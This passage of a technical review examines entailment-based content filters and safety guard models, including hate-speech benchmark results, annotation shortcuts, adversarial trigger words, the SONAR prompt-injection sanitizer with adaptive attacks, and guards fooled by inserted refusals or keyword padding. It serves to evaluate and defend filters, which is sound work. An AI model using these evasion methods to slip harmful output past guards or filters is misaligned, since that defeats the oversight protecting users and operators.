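These results show no sign that the model treats negation in the text as evidence of contradiction, another shortcut it might have learned from MultiNLI. The model flagged every negated positive statement, such as the claim that a group's lives "do not matter". Negation may have lowered some scores, but never by enough to cause a miss.

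These errors are therefore consistent with shortcuts inherited from NLI data, but they don't prove that this data is the cause. Röttger and colleagues say that HateCheck gives only indirect insight into why models fail, since a failure can come from the training data or from the type of model. To establish the cause, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their NLI training data.

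### Combining several hypotheses

Goldzycher and Schneider tried to correct the errors without retraining the model. They kept "That contains hate speech" as the main hypothesis and used additional hypotheses to check or override the model's result. Three of their four strategies remove hate speech flags, and the other adds them.

1. The target filter tests seven hypotheses, such as "This text is about women", one for each protected group in HateCheck. If the text entails none of them, the filter removes the flag.
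2. The counterspeech filter looks for quotation marks and replaces the quoted words with "[X]". It flags the text only if the quotation is hateful and the rest of the text entails "This text supports [X]".
3. The filter for reclaimed slurs removes the flag if the text entails "This text is about myself", because people often apply reclaimed slurs to themselves.
4. The check for dehumanising comparisons adds a flag if a text mentions a protected group, has a negative sentiment and is about a plague or animals such as rats or apes.

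The table gives the change in overall accuracy on HateCheck, in percentage points, and the groups of texts that gained and lost most.

| Strategy | Overall | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target filter | +3.3 | Abuse of unprotected groups, 11.3 to 95.2 | Hateful use of slurs, 85.4 to 70.8 |
| Counterspeech filter | +4.6 | Denouncements that quote hate, 0.0 to 100.0 | None |
| Reclaimed slurs filter | +0.7 | Reclaimed slurs, 33.3 to 65.4 | Implicit derogation, 89.3 to 79.3 |
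| Dehumanising comparisons | +0.2 | Hateful use of slurs, 85.4 to 88.2 | None |
| All four | +7.9 | Denouncements that quote hate, 0.0 to 100.0 | Implicit derogation, 89.3 to 76.4 |

Together the strategies raised accuracy to 87.3%. Calculated from the group sizes, the share of harmless texts that the system flagged fell from about 58% to 24%, while the share of hateful texts it missed rose from about 4% to 8%.

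The score on implicit derogation fell by 12.9 points because two of the filters removed correct flags. The target filter can fail when a text only implies which group it means. The filter for reclaimed slurs probably misclassifies hateful remarks that are also about the speaker, such as "I'd rather die than date" a member of some group. The target filter also lowered scores by 11 to 13 points on hateful texts with spaces between letters or digits in place of letters, because the model often failed to recognise the group's name.

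The perfect score on quoted denouncements doesn't show that the model can tell support from criticism. All 173 texts in that group reject the words they quote, so a rule that cleared every text with quotation marks would do equally well. Wording matters even more here than for the main hypothesis. "This text supports [X]" gave the right answer for all the texts, while "That example is for [X]" gave the wrong answer for all of them.

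The counterspeech filter also ignores any hate speech outside the quotation marks. When Goldzycher and Schneider applied the main hypothesis to the rest of the text, the whole gain disappeared. They think the model misclassified the strong negative emotions in the denouncements as hate. Adding the target filter to this second check recovered only 6.9 points on the group.

The hypotheses for detecting protected groups were generally accurate, but some were very sensitive to small changes in wording. "This is about religion" identified 75% of the texts about Muslims, while "That is about religion" identified only 21%. An operator who writes several hypotheses therefore has several chances to choose a bad wording, often without labelled data to check them. The full system also runs the model separately for each of 16 hypotheses instead of once, so it loses some of the speed that makes entailment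 filters attractive.

### Results on real comments

Goldzycher and Schneider designed the strategies around the model's errors on HateCheck, so part of the improvement there was to be expected. They also tested the strategies on *ETHOS*, a dataset they hadn't used for the design. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2020) built it from 998 YouTube and Reddit comments, of which 433 are hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would be about 57% accurate. They deliberately favoured comments that their own classifiers labelled with low confidence, so the comments are probably harder to classify than a random sample.

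| Method | Accuracy on ETHOS |
|---|---|
| Main hypothesis alone | 69.6 |
| With target filter, naming groups | 75.5 |
| With target filter, naming characteristics | 78.7 |
| With counterspeech filter | 69.6 |
| With reclaimed slurs filter | 71.3 |
| With dehumanising comparisons | 69.5 |
| With all four, naming characteristics | 79.6 |
| BERT trained on ETHOS | 80.0 |

The strategies added ten points. The system needs no labelled examples, yet it nearly matched a BERT model trained on roughly 900 of the labelled comments in each round of testing. Nearly all the improvement came from the target filter, which worked best with hypotheses about characteristics, such as "This text is about religion", because ETHOS defines hate speech in those terms. The counterspeech filter, the most useful strategy on HateCheck, had no effect.

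The target filter's success suggests that many errors on real comments come from the missing definition. But the filter only removes flags, which helps any system that raises too many false alarms, whatever their cause. A higher threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement.

### Languages with little labelled data

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) tested whether NLI training helps detect hate speech in languages with few labelled examples. They used a multilingual version of RoBERTa and evaluated it in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They first trained some models on NLI pairs in many languages, some on English hate speech, and some on both, then trained each one on up to 2,000 labelled examples in the test language.

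When there were few labelled examples, NLI training was clearly better than training on those examples alone, even for Italian and Portuguese, which the NLI pairs didn't include. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Training on English hate speech helped more than NLI training in every comparison, and combining the two added little. With 20 labelled Spanish tweets, for example, the multilingual model had an F1 score of 40 without the English data and 66 after training on English messages that people had written to be difficult for classifiers. With 2,000 tweets, the scores were 82 and 83. NLI training is therefore a reasonable substitute when there are no examples of the harm in any language, but hate speech seldom lacks them.

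The researchers also tried the first three strategies from the earlier paper. These helped on *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a version of the tests that has 27 groups in most languages and leaves out reclaimed slurs because many languages have no direct equivalent, but they mostly lowered scores on ordinary test data. Goldzycher and colleagues suggest that their model, which is smaller than bart-large-mnli, judged the additional hypotheses less reliably. Errors in the automatic translation of the hypotheses may also have contributed. The gains on ETHOS don't seem to carry over to other models and languages without further work.

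### Newer models and other harms

Few evaluations from 2025 and 2026 test entailment models on harmful content, and none seem to test them on self-harm. Bonagiri and colleagues covered six kinds of harm, including physical and sexual harm, but tested no entailment models.

Aarab's benchmark comes closest, since six of the 11 datasets he classes as topics concern toxic, threatening, sexist or otherwise offensive text. The average F1 score over all 11 was 37 for bart-large-mnli and 50 for the best entailment model, compared with 66 for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter reranker and 69 for Mistral-Nemo. The other five datasets include one with 56 political categories, so these averages don't measure toxicity detection alone, but they suggest that entailment models have fallen well behind larger alternatives on this kind of work. Developers still use bart-large-mnli. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach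 to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), the paper on SONAR, tests it as one of three possible models for a prompt injection filter and reports that all three performed similarly.

Aarab trained nine entailment models on a mixture of NLI datasets that leaves out SNLI because of concerns about data quality and label bias. All nine beat bart-large-mnli on the topic datasets, including one built on BERT-base, an older and much smaller model. The difference in NLI data is a plausible reason, but the mixture differs from MultiNLI in size and range of subjects as well as in artifacts.

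## What an attacker can exploit

Unlike HateCheck's texts, an attacker's texts are written to get past a particular filter, and the attacker can keep trying until one works. The usual entailment models are free to download and many filters keep the default threshold of 0.5, so an attacker can easily test attempts on a private copy of the model, guessing at the wording of the rule. The operator may see only the version that succeeds.

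### Who writes which sentence

A shortcut is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can change the sentence that sets it off.

| Use of the NLI model | Premise | Hypothesis | Shortcuts within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entailment filter | Attacker's text | Operator's rule | Word overlap with the rule, cues in the premise |
| Checking a summary against its source | Source document | Summary, which an attacker may influence | Hypothesis-only cues, word overlap with the source |
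| SONAR, first direction | User's instruction | Retrieved sentence | Hypothesis-only cues, word overlap with the instruction |
| SONAR, second direction | Retrieved sentence | User's instruction | Cues in the premise, word overlap with the instruction |

In an ordinary filter, attackers can't change the hypothesis or its bias, so they can't exploit the strongest artifacts in SNLI and MultiNLI unless the filter also uses untrusted text as the hypothesis.

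Attackers also differ in what they want. Most want a miss, but some want a false alarm on somebody else's text.

### Getting harmful text past a fixed rule

An attacker can evade a filter by expressing the harm in words that have little in common with the rule, as in the earlier example of a threat that only mentions a child's school. Avoiding the obvious words isn't always enough, since bart-large-mnli with its best hypothesis still flagged 89.3% of the implicit derogation in HateCheck. But the people who wrote those texts weren't searching for wordings that this model would miss.

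*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automatically searches for rewordings that fool a model. The program tries to preserve the text's meaning and grammar, and it fooled BERT on both text classification and entailment. According to the paper's summary, people still classified the altered texts correctly, so BERT must have relied on details of wording that readers could ignore. Rewording is therefore a plausible threat to entailment filters, although the experiments used models trained for each task, not an NLI model with a safety rule as its hypothesis.

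The attacker can also leave the harmful sentence unchanged and add other text around it. A filter that scores a whole message produces a single margin, which harmless sentences may lower. The drop needed to pass the filter depends on its threshold. A message with a margin of 1.5 scores 0.82, so it already passes a threshold of 0.9, but to pass a threshold of 0.5, the added text must lower the margin by more than 1.5.

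An attacker can also exploit filters that apply a softmax across labels, because raising one label's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose a message has an entailment score of 1.0 for violence and −1.0 for cooking. The softmax gives violence a probability of 0.88. If the attacker adds talk of recipes and the cooking score rises to 2.0, the probability of violence drops to 0.27, even though its entailment score hasn't changed. A filter that scores violence alone doesn't have this weakness.

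Checking each sentence separately limits the effect of padding, but it gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If 1% of harmless sentences trigger one and the errors are independent, a harmless document of 50 sentences has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The filter can also miss a threat that is only clear when two sentences are read together.

### Getting harmless text blocked

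To block someone else's text, an attacker usually needs the filter to score it together with text the attacker wrote. This could happen when the attacker comments on a shared page or posts one of many reviews that a shopping assistant reads. If the filter rejects the whole input, a single planted sentence can stop the assistant from using any of it.

This abuse can work without a shortcut, since the planted sentence can break the rule outright. But a shortcut would make the abuse harder to notice. If a filter reacts to one word of its rule, as in the example about the threat of rain, the planted sentence can look innocent to a moderator.

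The model bart-large-mnli flagged every HateCheck text that denounced hate speech by quoting it, so a filter built from such a model could block people who quote abuse to report it, including the victims. This could happen even if the abuser didn't know the filter existed.

### Additions that change the label of almost any pair

Attacks on the hypothesis show most clearly that someone can exploit annotation artifacts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single words that would change an NLI model's answer on almost any SNLI pair when added to the front of the hypothesis. They left the premise unchanged.

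They searched for the words using two models, ESIM and DAM. They then tested the words on new pairs with those models and a third not used in the search, a version of DAM with richer word representations (ELMo). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before adding a word and the average percentage after adding each of the five words reported for each label.

| Correct label | ESIM, before | ESIM, after | DAM, before | DAM, after | DAM with ELMo, before | DAM with ELMo, after |
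|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 | 0.8 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 | 3.8 | 79.7 | 16.0 | 83.0 | 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 | 78.3 | 84.8 | 66.6 | 85.2 | 65.8 |

One of the words made DAM label 99.4% of entailed pairs as contradictions. The words worked about as well on the third model as on the two used in the search, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model a system uses.

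Wallace and colleagues then compared the words with SNLI's artifacts, using the same PMI measure as Gururangan and colleagues. The effective words ranked very high for the label they pushed models towards. When they skipped the search and added words with a high PMI for contradiction, DAM's accuracy on entailed pairs fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Word counts from the dataset were therefore almost as useful for choosing attack words as the models themselves, which is strong evidence that the attack works because of artifacts.

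Changes in a sentence's meaning can't fully explain why adding a word worked. Some of the effective words were negative, but an ordinary noun with no negative meaning worked just as well.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, added randomly chosen words as a useful control. They also used ELECTRA-small, a newer type of model with the same architecture as BERT. They found the effective words with ESIM, without access to ELECTRA. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

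| Correct label | No addition | Random word | Chosen word | Chosen word, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2 | 71.2 | 25.8 | 90.1 |
| Neutral | 86.7 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 87.5 |
| Contradiction | 91.1 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 92.0 |

Adding a random word lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by 19 points, and most of the new errors were "neutral" labels. Those labels are often defensible, since the premise may not support the extra word. The chosen words lowered accuracy by another 45 points, and those additional errors are harder to defend.

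The last column shows the effect of one more pass of training on 6,000 examples, half of which had the chosen words added. This short repair hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pairs. But the test used the same additions as the training, so it doesn't rule out an attacker finding new ones that work.

In both experiments, it was easy to push a hypothesis towards contradiction but much harder to flip a contradictory pair. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models need word overlap to predict entailment, and a fixed addition can't increase the overlap for every pair. Verma and Agarwal point out that contradictory hypotheses already contain more telltale words, which an added word has to outweigh. Both explanations fit the data, and neither paper tests them against each other.

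An attacker can't add anything to the hypothesis of an ordinary filter. But with the hypothesis fixed, the filter is in effect a classifier of a single text. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a single-text classifier, a sentiment model of a type that predates BERT. When they put three words that express no sentiment in front of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews and from 86.6% to 23.6% on negative ones. None of these experiments tested fixed additions to the premise of an entailment filter. Such additions may work, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

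Many of the phrases added to reviews were gibberish, which a simple check could catch. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, searched for more natural phrases, which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. But they didn't exclude sentiment words, and at least one phrase was openly insulting. A positive review that starts with an insult is arguably no longer positive, so this is weak evidence that an inconspicuous phrase would work.

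### Entailment scores compared with similarity scores

NLI models look fragile under these attacks, and an operator needs to know how they compare with the alternatives. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tested NLI models as judges of translations and summaries. Most earlier measures score how closely a text resembles a reference known to be good.

Each test was a choice between a correct paraphrase in different words and a near copy of the reference that contained an error. In one reference, trade had increased to more than $100 billion a year. This amount was written as "one hundred billion dollars" in the paraphrase and changed to $814 billion in the near copy. A measure that rewards shared words will tend to score the near copy higher.

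| Measure | All errors | Errors of content only |
|---|---|---|
| Two NLI models | 85.0 and 86.6 | 92.1 and 92.3 |
| Ten other measures | 32.9 to 78.4 | 27.2 to 79.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct choices for translations with an English reference. HANS showed that word overlap misleads NLI models, and these results show that it misleads many similarity measures even more. The NLI models were much better than most of the other measures at detecting a changed name, number or pronoun, or an added or removed negation. They were close to chance on fluency errors such as jumbled word order, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling words often has little effect on them. Their lead mostly disappeared when they had to compare a translation with the original in another language. The better NLI model scored 79.3%, against 76.8% for the best alternative.

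Only one of the two NLI models was trained on ANLI, yet they scored about the same. This is another sign that adversarial training data doesn't guarantee robustness, though the models also differed in type.

MENLI supports the modest claim that entailment scores can be harder to fool than similarity scores. Software generated its test errors by rule, and nobody looked for errors that would specifically fool an NLI model. Chen and Eger also chose how to combine the three NLI probabilities partly by using the data behind their results, which may have inflated those results a little.

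In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for such weaknesses in tools that check a summary against its source, with the summary in the hypothesis slot. They replaced real summaries with stock phrases that had no factual content. On an NLI-based tool and three specialised ones, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the summaries they replaced.

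Adding a stock phrase to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors typically did. The NLI-based tool did not score corrected summaries any higher. An attacker who can influence a chatbot's answer, for example through a document it reads, might therefore make the answer look better supported without making it more accurate.

This is consistent with the finding that fixed additions rarely turn a contradiction into an entailment, because the two experiments measured different things. A phrase can raise a score by 0.1 without changing the label, and that is enough to cross the threshold if the original score was just below it.

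The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents altered to contain false statements. In about 3% of cases, it preferred a true summary that the document didn't support to a false summary that the document supported. With unaltered documents, it preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases.

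### How SONAR uses both slots

SONAR (Soumil Datta and colleagues, *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, May 2026) is the most thoroughly tested entailment filter for prompt injection. It removes sentences that seem not to belong from text that an AI system has retrieved, such as a web page or an email, before the system's language model reads it.

The main measure is an alignment score. For a premise $u$ and a hypothesis $v$, it is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction:

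$$\mathrm{align}(u,v)=p_e(u,v)-p_c(u,v)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Unlike the margin, it uses probabilities that include the neutral label, so unrelated sentences score close to zero. The earlier sentence about a grandfather in the war scored 0.88 under the margin rule, but its alignment is only 0.04 with the same raw scores.

SONAR then works as follows.

1. It splits the retrieved text into sentences $S_1, S_2, \dots$ and compares each with the user's instruction $I$ in both directions. The first score, $a_i=\mathrm{align}(I,S_i)$, treats the sentence as the hypothesis. The second, $c_i=p_c(S_i,I)$, treats it as the premise and measures how strongly it contradicts the instruction.
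2. It calculates how unusual each score is within that text, in standard deviations from the mean (a *z*-score), and adds the results to give a suspicion score, $q_i=z(c_i)+z(-a_i)$. Any sentence whose $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean becomes a seed.
3. It also tests each sentence against fixed hypotheses such as "This sentence is an instruction or command". A score of 0.5 or more makes the sentence a seed too.
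4. If there are no outliers, the most suspicious sentence becomes a seed anyway.
5. It extends the seeds to neighbouring sentences that also fit the instruction poorly, and to those that the NLI model links closely to a seed. It deletes all of these and joins up the rest.

Comparing sentences within one text helps when all the scores are low. In the paper's example, an injected command in a technical manual has a contradiction score of only 0.20. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss the command, but it still stands out because the manual's average score is 0.01.

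### How well it works

Datta and colleagues first tested SONAR on 208 tasks from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, each with accompanying text. The injected command told the model to print a particular word. Across five language models and four styles of attack, the command succeeded in 33% to 98% of cases without a defence and in at most 2.4% with SONAR.

BIPIA, a second benchmark, has more realistic tasks and can place the injected command anywhere in the text. Task fidelity in the table is the score out of 100 that a language model gave the response for how well it did what the user asked.

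| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SONAR | Task fidelity, no defence | Task fidelity, SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32.5% | 2.0% | 51.0 | 66.5 |
| Code | 83.0% | 15.0% | 10.5 | 44.7 |
| Question answering | 26.5% | 2.0% | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Summaries | 32.0% | 0.0% | 45.5 | 69.3 |

SONAR does much worse on code, although it still beat the nine other defences, the best of which let through 36.5%. Datta and colleagues explain that its sentence splitting and NLI scores suit ordinary prose, and that it sometimes deletes too much from code. This limitation matters because coding assistants read a lot of untrusted text and can often run commands.

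On a third benchmark, attacks against SONAR succeeded between 0% and 8.7% of the time, depending on the injected task. The paper describes SONAR's rates on the classification tasks as the lowest of any defence, but in its own results another defence, PromptLocate, did better on three of the five. PromptLocate did much worse on BIPIA, however.

SONAR also reduces task fidelity when there is no attack, because it nearly always deletes at least one sentence. The paper reports a mean loss of 4.3 points on clean inputs (the figures it lists for the five models average 4.1). That is surprisingly small for texts that averaged 2.2 sentences, perhaps partly because task fidelity deliberately excludes factual correctness, so a response could lose an important fact and still score well.

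### Attacks designed against SONAR

Datta and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The first added text to each injected sentence to make the NLI model detect less contradiction with the user's instruction. The second broke the injected command into pieces and mixed them with sentences that fit the user's instruction. The third repeated the command.

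| Attack | Highest success rate | Task fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the contradiction score | 1.92% | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| Mixing in suitable sentences | 0.96% | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Repetition | 2.40% | 0.81 to 0.91 |

These rates are very low. The highest, 2.40%, is five texts out of 208, and the rate was already between 0% and 1.9% without the adaptive attacks.

SONAR's use of several signals may explain this. The score $c_i$ treats the injected sentence as the premise, and $a_i$ treats it as the hypothesis, so $a_i$ can still be suspicious after an attacker lowers $c_i$. The test for commands uses a third hypothesis. The injected sentence has to get past all of these and still work as an instruction to the language model. Deleting neighbours adds further protection. When the researchers removed only the seeds, the success rate of one ordinary style of attack rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

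The slots may also favour SONAR. To evade $a_i$, an attacker has to make a hypothesis look less like a contradiction, and the additions Wallace and colleagues tested worked worst in that direction. This is only an inference, because their pairs came from photo captions and their models were older.

The same reasoning suggests that SONAR is more exposed to the opposite attack, where someone tries to make it delete useful text. This requires pushing hypotheses towards contradiction, which is the easy direction. As published, the algorithm also deletes everything between the first and last seeds, so suspicious sentences far apart in a document can make it delete the harmless text between them.

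Task fidelity fell to between 0.67 and 0.69 when the attackers mixed in other sentences, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 under the ordinary attacks. Datta and colleagues attribute the drop to the attack garbling the text. They may be right, but they don't report how much harmless text SONAR deleted, or how well the language model performed on the same garbled text with SONAR off. None of their tests covers an attacker whose goal is to get text deleted.

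### What the tests leave open

The first adaptive attack targeted one signal. A more determined attacker would try to satisfy all the signals at once, which the paper doesn't test. It acknowledges that attackers with full knowledge of SONAR might find better disguises.

The adaptive tests also used short texts. The AlpacaFarm texts averaged 3.2 sentences after the simplest ordinary attack. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the outlier rule can't choose a seed. The test for commands, or the rule that always picks the most suspicious sentence, must have chosen many of the seeds. This could explain why changing SONAR's thresholds had no effect on the results, though Datta and colleagues attribute that to a wide gap between the scores of injected and harmless sentences.

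It is also unclear how much SONAR relies on comparing each sentence with the user's instruction. The instruction is the same premise for every sentence in a text, so differences in $a_i$ can come from the sentences alone. Many injected commands tell the model to ignore or disregard something, and an NLI model might treat such negative wording as a sign of contradiction whatever the premise. In that case, an annotation artifact would be helping the filter, and an attacker might get past the filter by phrasing the command positively.

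The researchers didn't run a hypothesis-only baseline, which would help settle this. The test would be to remove the user's instruction, or replace it with an unrelated one, and see whether SONAR still finds the injected sentences.

The paper tested three encoders, and one style of attack succeeded 3.4% of the time with bart-large-mnli, 1.4% with the base version of DeBERTa-v3 and 0.5% with the large version. The paper suggests that training data is part of the reason, but it did not compare encoders that differ only in their NLI data. The BART and DeBERTa models also differ in architecture, and the two DeBERTa models also differ in size. The attack succeeded on only seven, three and one texts, respectively, so the differences in success rate rest on very few cases.

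Nobody appears to have published an independent test of SONAR as of early December 2026. Outside tests matter because developers rarely find every weakness in their own defence. For example, DataSentinel, a rival detector, had a reported attack success rate of 0%, but Datta and colleagues raised it to 96.5% with an attack designed against it.

Later work on a different filter suggests that long documents may be harder to protect. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that, like SONAR, removes suspicious passages from retrieved text, but it doesn't use an NLI model. The paper tests it against an attacker with full knowledge of the algorithm, who plants two passages on the document's own subject, one at each end. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases on short documents and 23.2% on long ones. SONAR might resist this attack better, but its adaptive tests didn't include long documents.

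## Similar shortcuts in dedicated safety classifiers

Guard models learn directly from safety labels rather than from NLI data. If they have similar shortcuts, the problem is common to labelled data in general, and replacing an entailment filter with a guard model won't necessarily solve it.

### Refusals that make harmful responses look safe

Many guards check a chatbot's response as well as the user's prompt. To get training examples, developers often have a safety-trained language model write harmless responses to harmful prompts, and a model without safety training write harmful ones. Safety-trained models tend to refuse such prompts, so the harmless examples are full of refusals. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted these refusals in two widely used training sets.

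| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A program that called every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would correctly label 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Like a hypothesis-only baseline, it would score well without doing the task. A response can decline a request in one sentence and give dangerous instructions in the next, but WildGuardMix has no example of this.

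To find out whether guards had learned the rule, Feng and colleagues added one short refusal to responses that were known to be harmful and left the rest of the text alone. They tried three refusals, and three control sentences that refused nothing. Their detection failure rate for position $s$ (the start, middle or end of the response) is

$$\mathrm{DFR}(s)=\frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{x\in D_H}\max_{p\in P} I_{p,s}(x)$$

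Here $D_H$ is the set of harmful responses and $P$ is the set of three refusals. $I_{p,s}(x)$ is 1 if the guard labels the original response $x$ harmful but labels it unharmful when refusal $p$ is at position $s$, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a response counts as a failure if any of the three refusals flips the label. If a guard catches 70 of 100 harmful responses and the refusals flip 35 of those, the rate is 35%, even though the guard now misses half of the responses it originally caught.

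The table gives the rates for nine guards on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful responses, with the added sentence at the start. The last column shows the rate after a repair described below.

| Guard | Training data | Refusal | Control | Refusal, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72 | 0.71 | 2.85 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71 | 4.98 | 11.70 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96 | 5.67 | 8.51 |
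| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09 | 4.61 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38 | 4.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87 | 4.96 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03 | 3.90 | 0.00 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57 | 5.28 | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93 | 3.55 | – |

WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful responses without the refusals, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Its worst result was 59.39%, when the refusal came at the end of responses from the Aegis2 test set.

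Nvidia's two Nemotron guards reacted little more to refusals than to control sentences. Their training data, Aegis2, includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which do something other than refuse, such as explaining the danger or offering safer help. Feng and colleagues consider the contrast consistent with their explanation. It is suggestive, but the guards also differ in other ways, and nobody has trained the same guard on both kinds of data. The added responses also teach a guard only that a harmless response needn't contain a refusal; they don't teach it that a harmful response may contain one.

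The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard show little sign of the shortcut at the start of a response, where the gap between refusals and control sentences is only about two points. Llama Guard 3 did worse when the refusal came at the end, with failure rates on the Aegis2 test set of 39.09% for the small version and 23.86% for the large one. However, the control sentences were tested only at the start, so some of these failures may come from adding any sentence at the end, whether or not it is a refusal.

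The shortcut depends on more than a single word. An incomplete refusal flipped less than 5% of WildGuard's verdicts, the complete sentence flipped 21.35%, and the same sentence with an apology flipped 37.72%. WildGuard also outputs a label for whether a response is a refusal, and the harm verdict often changed without a change in that label. When an added refusal flipped the harm verdict, the refusal label changed from compliance to refusal in only 61.6% of cases for WildGuard and 18.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

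### Switching off the components responsible

Feng and colleagues then repaired seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two from Nvidia. They used the following method for most guards.

1. Collect up to 300 cases where a refusal at the start flips the guard's verdict, plus 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals.
2. Attach an on-off switch to every attention head and every neuron in the guard's other layers, and leave the weights unchanged.
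3. Train the switches so that the guard gives its normal answers to the ordinary responses with one group of components on, and repeats its mistakes with only the other group on. A penalty keeps the second group small.
4. Permanently disable the second group.

The repair removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components and reduced the mean failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%. All the training cases had the refusal at the start, but failures also fell when it was in other positions. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in the repair, the mean rate fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The guards' mean F1 score for detecting harmful responses hardly changed, and they could still recognise real refusals.

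Some individual results were weaker than the averages. GuardReasoner-1B still failed on 11.70% of responses. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of harmful responses after the repair, up from 64%, but its F1 score fell slightly. This implies that only about 56% of its flags were correct, down from about 70%, so part of its improvement came from calling more responses harmful in general. The product of experts had a similar side effect on HANS. The tests used the same three refusals as the training cases, so they don't show that the repair works against other wordings.

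### Keywords in users' prompts

Guards that check prompts have learned cues too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, a paper from the LLMSEC workshop, searched the training data of WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard for words that predict the label. They scored each word $w$ and label $y$ by

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is the PMI that Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI. Multiplying it by $p(w,y)$, how often the word and label occur together, keeps rare words from ranking highest. In WildGuard's data, the strongest cues for "safe" were the question mark and words typical of questions, because safe prompts are mostly questions and harmful ones are often commands.

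Tasawong and colleagues first made meaningless prompts out of words associated with harm. Both guards generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words in them grew. This is weak evidence of a fault, since it's hard to say how a guard should classify a meaningless string of alarming words.

The reverse test, which is more informative, added up to 100 words associated with safety to the end of 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard accepted as many as 135 of them, compared with 20 for WildGuard. Judging by the guards' ordinary scores on this benchmark, NemoGuard would have accepted about 40 without the additions and WildGuard about five. NemoGuard comes from the Aegis2 project, whose data seemed to protect guards against the refusal shortcut, so resistance to one shortcut evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

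They also linked WildGuard's false alarms on six benchmarks to the vocabulary of the safe prompts. On XSTest, where safe prompts contain nearly as many "safe" words as those in the training data, 98.4% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged were harmful. On ORBench, where they contain less than half as many, the figure was 39.9%. But this measure also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark includes, and the figure for JailbreakBench, which has the fewest "safe" words, was 68.8%. XSTest's harmful prompts also have a higher share of "safe" words than its safe prompts do (36.2% against 29.4%), yet WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them, which is evidence against a simple keyword rule. The keywords seem to influence WildGuard's classifications but not to determine most of them.

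To reduce the influence of keywords, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled each prompt's words, ran WildGuard on the shuffled text, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. Discounting words associated with harm raised the average share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to as much as 75.0%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Discounting "safe" words had the opposite effect. Changing the threshold for flagging a prompt produces a similar trade-off, so the method may not have made WildGuard much better at understanding prompts.

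### Harmless text that prompt injection defences reject

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of defence for false alarms caused by single words, position and topic. Defended language models have had extra training to ignore injected instructions. The ones tested were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign. External filters are separate classifiers that check text before a language model reads it, as entailment filters do.

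Only the test of single words covered external filters. It used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. The table gives the percentage of prompts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with attack words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
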